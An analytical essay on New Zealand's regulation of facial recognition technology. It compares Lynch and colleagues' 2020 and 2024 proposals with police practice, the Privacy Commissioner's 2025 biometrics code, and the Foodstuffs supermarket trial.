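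Lynch did not want to prohibit everything in the meantime. *Beyond the Ban* (Lynch, 2022) had set out the alternative, and her 2024 chapter with Campbell cites that essay for the idea that the law can forbid unacceptable uses and allow less hazardous ones.

The chapter covers only public bodies and, like the 2020 report, argues that the rules should depend on how the technology is used. Lynch and Campbell then consider the softer controls that New Zealand already had. As in 2020, they object to principles such as the Algorithm Charter's because nobody can enforce them.

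Police self-regulation goes further, and the authors describe the review, the expert panel and the published list of police technology in some detail. They object that such restraint is "probably driven as much by perceptions of social licence and public attitudes as principle", so police can change the policy if the public mood changes. In research that RNZ quoted in 2024, Lynch warned more sharply of "internal policy settings changing due to changes in leadership or attitudes".

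Lynch and Campbell therefore want public bodies to use FRT only with explicit statutory authority and after ethical review. A code of practice would supply the detail. Someone independent would approve and oversee operations, checking that each was necessary and proportionate, and a "robust regulator" like Scotland's biometrics commissioner would supervise the whole system. In 2020 they had asked the government only to consider a police statute, but here they recommend one.

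Lynch and Campbell drew support from two Australian proposals. In 2021 the Australian Human Rights Commission called for legislation on high-risk uses, with a moratorium until it passed. A year later, researchers at the University of Technology Sydney published a model law that would put a regulator with human rights expertise and adequate funding in charge. To show the danger of waiting, Lynch and Campbell cited New South Wales, where an industry body announced a plan to put FRT in all pubs and clubs after the state government dropped its reform. The example illustrates a legal gap well, but the gap concerns private use of FRT, and the chapter's own proposals would not close it.

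The proposal's scope is also unclear. Taken literally, it would require Parliament to authorise an officer's use of Face ID on a work phone. The authors presumably did not intend this, but they do not say which uses would need authorisation. They also do not settle who would approve an operation, a question the 2020 report had left open too.

Lynch (2024), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Policing and Security*, published in the journal *Laws*, used three case studies to examine why FRT is hard to regulate. Lynch recognises that FRT can threaten privacy, free expression and assembly, but also that it can help police investigate serious crime and counter threats to security, in which the public has a collective interest.

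### Would prohibition be better?

Some scholars want to go further. The legal scholar Lindsey Barrett argued in 2020 for banning FRT for children and for everyone else. One reason for a broad ban is that harmless uses make harmful ones easier to introduce. Lynch and Chen reported that members of a British citizens' panel on biometrics had the same worry.

Lynch and Chen answered convincingly that a blanket ban would also catch low-risk systems, such as software that helps police find victims in huge collections of child abuse images. But this argument is much weaker against a ban on live FRT alone, which they did not reject. They wrote that if police could not meet the conditions for lifting the pause, they should consider ruling out live FRT permanently. Lynch is therefore closer to the campaigners on live FRT, the most controversial use, than the title *Beyond the Ban* suggests.

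Gikay (2026), responding to a British government consultation, objected to bans and moratoria because they prevent anyone from collecting the evidence that good regulation needs. This is a fair point about New Zealand, where the pause means nobody has local results. However, the country can learn a good deal from police forces overseas. It could also answer the most important local question about accuracy, without scanning the public, by testing software on Māori and Pacific volunteers.

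### Is police policy enough?

Police did hold back from live FRT, and 89 database searches in two and a half years is a modest number. In *Our place in the face race*, a feature for the New Zealand Police Association, Amos described a careful process in which a supervisor approves each request, the software produces a list of candidates, a trained examiner compares the faces, and a second examiner checks the work. Investigators treat the result as a lead, not as evidence.

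Chen now works for police as a technology adviser. Biometric Update reported Chen's view that recent American tests show no meaningful ethnic or gender bias in commercial systems. That weakens the older evidence in the 2021 review, but it does not replace tests on Māori and Pacific faces.

There are also signs of the problem that worried Lynch. In 2021 police told the reviewers that they would search firearms licence photographs only if the incident involved a firearm. In Amos's article, a senior officer lists those photographs among the images the software searches, without mentioning that condition. The condition may still apply, but a licence holder has no easy way to find out. According to the article, the team began with serious crime and hopes to cover other offending as it grows. That expansion may be reasonable, but police can decide on it themselves.

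Police unlawfully gathered thousands of ordinary photographs, mostly of young Māori, and in 2024 were trying to delete them on the Privacy Commissioner's orders. This is the strongest evidence against relying on police policy, because internal rules did not prevent the practice and an outside body with legal powers had to require a remedy.

A statute would not necessarily be stricter, however. The European Union's AI Act permits some live FRT for serious crimes, while New Zealand's police policy rules out nearly all of it. Parliament might well give police more freedom than they now allow themselves. The better argument for a statute is that Parliament would have to debate the change in public, and an independent body could then enforce the limits. Those grounds support Lynch and Campbell's case much better than a prediction that police will abandon their caution, which had not happened by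 2024.

### The live FRT debate in 2026

The evidence on live FRT has grown since the 2021 review. In its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, Britain's Home Office credited the technology with 962 arrests by London's Metropolitan Police in the year to September 2025, including for rape and robbery. This is strong evidence that live FRT helps police find people.

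Police scan many faces for each arrest they make. Statewatch's *England* (2026) reports that Essex police scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests, or one for about every 19,000 scans. For London, it reports only 44 arrests from 1.7 million scans in the first four months of 2026. The Home Office's number would imply about 320 arrests in four months, so the two sources may be counting different operations.

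None of these figures shows how many of the same people police would have caught by other means. Lynch told Policing Insight in 2024 that live FRT "is a choice, not a zero-sum game" and that other methods might achieve the same results.

FRT has also spread in Britain without specific legislation. In May 2026 the Metropolitan Police used live FRT to police a protest for the first time. Big Brother Watch complained in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that police forces and businesses had taken up the technology with no law written for it, and argued that a legal framework was now urgent.

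The question came up in New Zealand when police in Western Australia began a trial around Perth in which cameras in marked cars compare passing faces with a watchlist of about 4,000 people, including wanted offenders, registered sex offenders and missing people. Police there say they do not keep faces that don't match. The New Zealand Police Association, which represents officers, set out the arguments on both sides and said New Zealand's own debate "has barely begun".

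The Association's immediate concern was the Policing Amendment Bill, which was awaiting its second reading when the Association wrote. The Bill responds to *Tamiefuna v R*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision that left police unsure about their powers to take and keep images. It would confirm that police can collect and keep photographs, video and audio in the course of their duties, but it does not expressly authorise facial recognition. Police would therefore have a clearer power to gather the images that FRT depends on, without the statute Lynch and Campbell wanted on how police may search them.

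## The Privacy Commissioner's biometrics code and how it compares, 2021 to 2026

Parliament has not passed the statute that Lynch and Campbell wanted, but in 2025 the Privacy Commissioner issued the code of practice that Lynch and colleagues had recommended in 2020. The Commissioner's office had previously thought that New Zealand did not need one.

### From "sufficient" to a "strong case"

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Taking the measure of biometrics* (2021) lists the 2020 report's call for greater regulation among the concerns that prompted the office to set out its first position. But the office reasoned that biometric information is personal information, so the Privacy Act already regulated it "to a significant extent". IAPP's *NZ privacy commissioner outlines regulation of biometrics* (2021), a notice from the privacy profession's international association, quotes the office's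 October 2021 position paper as calling the Act's principles and tools "currently sufficient".

The office expected organisations to complete a privacy impact assessment for every biometric project and to have a "strong business case" for going ahead, according to *OPC releases position on biometrics regulation*, a summary by the law firm Lane Neave. Organisations had no legal duty to meet these expectations.

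The Office of the Privacy Commissioner changed its view after reviewing that position. In August 2022, its *Privacy regulation of biometrics in Aotearoa New Zealand* found "a strong case for further action". Organisations were using biometrics more, and in more ways. Comparable countries had tighter controls, and Māori had raised concerns about bias, accuracy and images of traditional tattoos. The office also thought clearer rules would help it take compliance action, which is consistent with the 2020 report's criticism of open standards such as "reasonable".

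The 2022 paper cites Lynch and colleagues three times, for their call for regulation, their discussion of risk and their recommendation of a code. Their report clearly influenced the office, but the Law Commission and the Privacy Foundation had also recommended a code, and supermarkets' use of FRT was making the issue harder to ignore. Kohere (2022), in *Why the Privacy Commissioner has done an about-turn on facial recognition technology*, reported that Foodstuffs North Island was using FRT in 29 stores.

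The Commissioner also had the power to issue a code, whereas the office could only advocate for legislation and did not plan to focus on that in the short term. From then on, the work concentrated on the part of the 2020 case that the Commissioner could adopt.

### How the proposals changed

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner received 100 submissions, with roughly equal support for a code and for further guidance. In December 2022 the Commissioner announced that the office would explore a code, and in July 2023 it published detailed proposals in *A potential biometrics code of practice*. The proposed rules would usually have required organisations to get people's consent, offer them an alternative and let them withdraw later. They would also have banned biometric processing for targeted marketing, for detecting emotions or health information, and for sorting people by characteristics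 such as ethnicity. Digital Identity NZ (2023), an industry group, objected that rules covering "any uses" of biometrics exceeded the Commissioner's mandate, and wanted them limited to identification and verification.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner (2024) dropped the general consent rule in the exposure draft it released in April 2024, which included consent only as one example in a list of possible safeguards. The Office asked about proportionality, transparency and uses that should be off limits. In December 2024, its *Biometric Processing Privacy Code* (2024) moved the list of safeguards into guidance, on the grounds that there were too many to list usefully and that the right ones depended on the context.

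The December draft also dropped a restriction on web scraping, the automated collection of material from websites. Clearview AI built its database by scraping. Under the final Code, an agency can collect a face image from publicly available information instead of from the person. The agency must still pass the Code's other tests, but a specific rule on scraping would have been a clearer barrier to another database like Clearview's.

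The Commissioner asked Ben Keith, a barrister, whether the December draft was consistent with New Zealand's human rights obligations. Keith (2024) concluded in *Draft Biometric Processing Privacy Code* that it was. He cites the 2020 report when discussing the different uses of biometric data and as an example of calls for law reform. His question was narrower than theirs, because a code can respect human rights and still leave agencies without the independent oversight that Lynch and her co-authors wanted.

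### What the Code requires

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025* (2025) covers companies and public bodies that use computer systems to verify, identify or categorise people by their physical or behavioural characteristics. It does not cover DNA, health information that a health agency holds, or a guard who compares a face with a photograph by eye. The Commissioner made the Code on 21 July 2025 and published it on 6 August. It has applied to new biometric processing since 3 November 2025 and to existing processing since 3 August 2026.

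This definition solves a problem with the Scottish wording Lynch and her colleagues had suggested. A school's class photographs come under the Code only if someone intends to put them through biometric software.

Rule 1 contains the main test. Before an agency collects biometric information:

1. It must have a lawful purpose connected with its work.
2. The processing must be necessary. It must be effective, and no alternative with less privacy risk could reasonably achieve the purpose as effectively.
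3. The agency must have put reasonable safeguards in place.
4. It must believe, on reasonable grounds, that the processing is proportionate to its likely impact on people.

To judge proportionality, the agency weighs the benefit against the privacy risk and considers the cultural impact on Māori. The risks include bias, later use of the system for other purposes, and surveillance that deters people from exercising rights such as protest. A public benefit, or a clear benefit to the people scanned, only has to outweigh the risk, but a private benefit to the agency must outweigh it "to a substantial degree". A shop would therefore struggle to justify facial recognition by a small saving on staff costs.

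An agency that cannot yet show necessity may run a trial for up to six months and extend it once for up to six more. Safeguards, notice and proportionality still apply. Trials are a sensible way to get evidence, but a system could scan people for a year before anyone finds out it was unnecessary. It is also hard to see how an agency can properly weigh a benefit it has not yet established.

Agencies must tell people clearly, before or when they collect biometric information, that they are collecting it, why, and whether there is an alternative, though they do not have to provide one.

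Rule 10 restricts categorisation. An agency generally may not infer someone's emotions, personality or mental state, or sort people by characteristics such as ethnicity or sexual orientation. There are exceptions for accessibility, serious threats to safety and research with ethical approval, but consent alone does not permit an agency to infer emotions. An agency may estimate age, infer health information with the person's express authorisation, and monitor fatigue or attention where that is necessary for safety.

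Police must also follow the Code. They can use law-enforcement exceptions to the rules on notice, collection from the person, reuse and disclosure, but rule 1 has no such exception, so if they decided to use live facial recognition, they would have to show that it was necessary and have reasonable grounds to think it proportionate. The Code is looser for intelligence agencies, which do not have to give notice or follow the limits on categorisation.

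Rule 10 may also restrict searches of firearms licence photographs. If an agency did not collect a photograph under rule 1, it generally may not run biometric software on it unless doing so is necessary for the purpose for which the agency obtained it. The law-enforcement exception later in the rule does not override this limit. On a plain reading, police could use old licence photographs to catch a banned person applying under another name, but not to identify a robber. Lynch and colleagues made almost the same distinction in 2020. However, police might define the original purpose more broadly, and another statute could authorise the search.

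The council that wants to scan its main street for banned library users would also find the Code harder to satisfy than the Act alone. It would have to show that a camera at the library door could not protect staff as effectively, and justify scanning everyone else on the street. But the council itself would still be the first to judge whether it had met these requirements.

The Code creates no penalties of its own, and a breach leads to the same remedies as a breach of the privacy principles. The Commissioner's office enforces the Code and investigates complaints (Biometric Update, *New Zealand rolls out biometric privacy code*). The Commissioner has since added rule 3A to match IPP 3A and must begin a review of the Code by November 2028.

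### The Foodstuffs trial

A supermarket trial gives the best local indication of how the proportionality test might work, although it ended before the Code existed. The Commissioner recommended that Foodstuffs North Island run the trial, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*. From 8 February to 7 September 2024, cameras in 25 supermarkets compared every visitor's face with a watchlist. The Commissioner, Michael Webster, monitored the trial and announced a formal inquiry in April 2024. He asked whether FRT reduced serious crime, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether safeguards made the intrusion acceptable, questions that closely resembled those in rule 1.

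The evidence of benefit came from Scarlatti, an analytics firm that Foodstuffs paid to evaluate the trial. Scarlatti estimated that FRT cut serious harmful behaviour by about 16 percent and prevented about 100 serious incidents, as RNZ (2024) reported. Its director attributed about half of that reduction to staff approaching people the system had flagged.

The trial was weaker evidence about alternatives. The original plan was to compare stores with and without FRT. But according to Sagen's *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a critique on the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties website that draws on the inquiry report, the stores without FRT stopped reporting regularly, so the evaluator relied more on changes over time. That made it harder to separate the effect of FRT from other changes, or to tell whether something like extra guards would have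 worked as well. The evidence for necessity was therefore weaker than the 16 percent figure suggests, but Sagen goes too far in concluding that continued use is unlawful, because the law does not demand a perfect experiment.

The system made nearly 226 million scans, including repeat scans of the same people, and deleted 99.999 percent of the images within a minute. It produced 1,742 alerts, or about one for every 130,000 scans, and staff confirmed 1,208 of them as matches. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* credits several safeguards with reducing the intrusion. Stores limited their watchlists to people who had engaged in seriously harmful behaviour. They did not list children or share the watchlists. Two trained staff had to check each alert. During the trial, Foodstuffs also raised the similarity score needed to trigger an alert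 from 90 to 92.5 percent.

The checks sometimes failed. Staff approached the wrong person nine times and asked two of those people to leave, according to RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025). The inquiry attributed all nine to human error. Sagen quotes a broader estimate from the inquiry report that in up to 13 cases staff either skipped the two-person check or found afterwards that they had the wrong person. Sagen also counts as potential failures another 104 alerts for which store notes were unclear or incomplete. That probably overstates the problem, but because the records are so poor, the true number of mistaken approaches could be higher than nine.

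In June 2025 Webster found that the trial had complied with the Privacy Act. He could not be sure that the software was free of bias against Māori and Pacific people, and expected Foodstuffs to monitor accuracy by skin tone. In late 2024, Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* had criticised the company for gathering no evidence on racial discrimination. That December, a woman took a discrimination claim to the Human Rights Review Tribunal after staff wrongly ejected her from a Rotorua supermarket. Agencies must now weigh the risk of bias under the Code, but they cannot do so properly without the measurements that this trial lacked.

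The Commissioner's role was also awkward because he recommended the trial, his office advised on the safeguards, and he then ruled on whether the result was lawful. There is no sign that the early involvement distorted the finding, and it probably made the system safer, since his office had recommended immediate deletion. But this overlap of roles had made Lynch and colleagues cautious in 2020.

The decision did not approve FRT for every shop, and law firm Buddle Findlay's analysis, *Privacy Commissioner Finds Foodstuffs' Use Of Facial Recognition Technology Justified*, stressed that each business needs its own strong justification. Retail NZ, the industry body, said several other retailers were already looking into the technology.

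### Objections to the Code

The December 2024 draft drew 146 submissions, 97 from members of the public and 49 from organisations. Advocacy groups and some government agencies doubted that organisations would assess their own systems objectively, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Summary of submissions* (2025). Some wanted the code to require agencies to publish their proportionality assessments. The office replied that the Commissioner probably lacked the power to require this, so agencies need only say where people can find an assessment, if it is public, or whether people can ask for it. This reply strengthens the 2020 argument that New Zealand needed legislation as well as a code.

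Many members of the public wanted consent or a way to opt out. Biometric Update's *Consumer and legal groups say New Zealand's biometrics code still has deficiencies* reported that Consumer NZ objected to the removal of the consent safeguard, and that critics also thought oversight was insufficient. Keith pointed out that people often cannot give informed consent because they cannot foresee how an organisation might use or combine their data. A general consent rule would also defeat a watchlist, since someone a shop had banned for violence would refuse. Neither problem rules out a right to an alternative where a gym or an employer uses biometrics to check who someone is, and the Code could have included that right without affecting security watchlists.

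Māori groups had told the office that biometric information is *tapu* (sacred) and connected to *whakapapa*. The office decided to strengthen protection for everyone instead of writing separate rules for Māori data. It reasoned that organisations usually could not tell whose data was Māori without collecting ethnicity, which is itself sensitive. Some submitters objected to singling out one group at all. The office's practical objection is sound, but it does not address who should have authority over the data. Under the Code, the agency that wants the system decides how much its cultural impact matters.

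Industry complained mostly about cost and breadth. NZTech, which represents technology companies, called the definitions too broad and the necessity test unreasonably high. The office gave organisations already using biometrics twelve months to comply instead of nine, broadened the trial provision and made what it called a small clarification to the necessity test. That clarification probably matters in practice, because an alternative now rules out biometrics only if it could work "as effectively".

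The office kept its limit on emotion recognition, although more submitters opposed the limit than supported it. Opponents wanted to protect its use in settings such as call centres, gambling venues and police management of crowds at protests. The office also tightened the rule on attention tracking, restricting it to safety purposes, after submitters warned about intrusive monitoring of employees.

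### How the Code compares with the 2020 proposals

This table compares the Code with what Lynch and her co-authors asked for in 2020, but the judgements in it are not theirs.

| Proposal in 2020 | Position under the Code |
|---|---|
| Code of practice for biometrics | Met |
| Special legal category for biometric information | Partly met. Stricter rules cover automated processing, but Parliament has not put the category in the Act. |
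| Compulsory privacy impact assessments with independent assessors, consultation and a published summary | Partly met. Agencies must assess necessity and proportionality, but can do so alone and in private. |
| Openness about uses, error rates and sharing | Partly met. Agencies must notify people, but need not publish error rates. |
| Protection of Māori interests | Partly met. Agencies must consider cultural impacts, but Māori have no share in the decision. |
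| Rights to object, to erasure and to portability | Unmet |
| Independent Biometrics Commissioner | Unmet |
| Police statute and formal moratorium on live FRT | Unmet |
| Reasonable suspicion before police search stored images | Unmet, although rule 10 may limit which images they can search |
| Limits on police access to passport and driver licence photographs | Unmet |
| Independent oversight or authorisation of state FRT in public places | Unmet |

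The Code is stricter than the 2020 proposals on mood inference. Lynch and colleagues classed it as high-risk, whereas the Commissioner prohibited most of it.

The lack of a right to erasure matters most for private systems. Agencies must delete biometric information once they no longer need it for a lawful purpose, but a shopper cannot require a store to delete a face template sooner.

Most of the other unmet proposals concern the state, and several needed Parliament to act. The Commissioner can investigate a police system under his existing powers, but the Code does not require him to inspect such systems regularly or approve them in advance. His office examined Foodstuffs' cameras for more than a year, but no rule guarantees the same scrutiny of the police image database.
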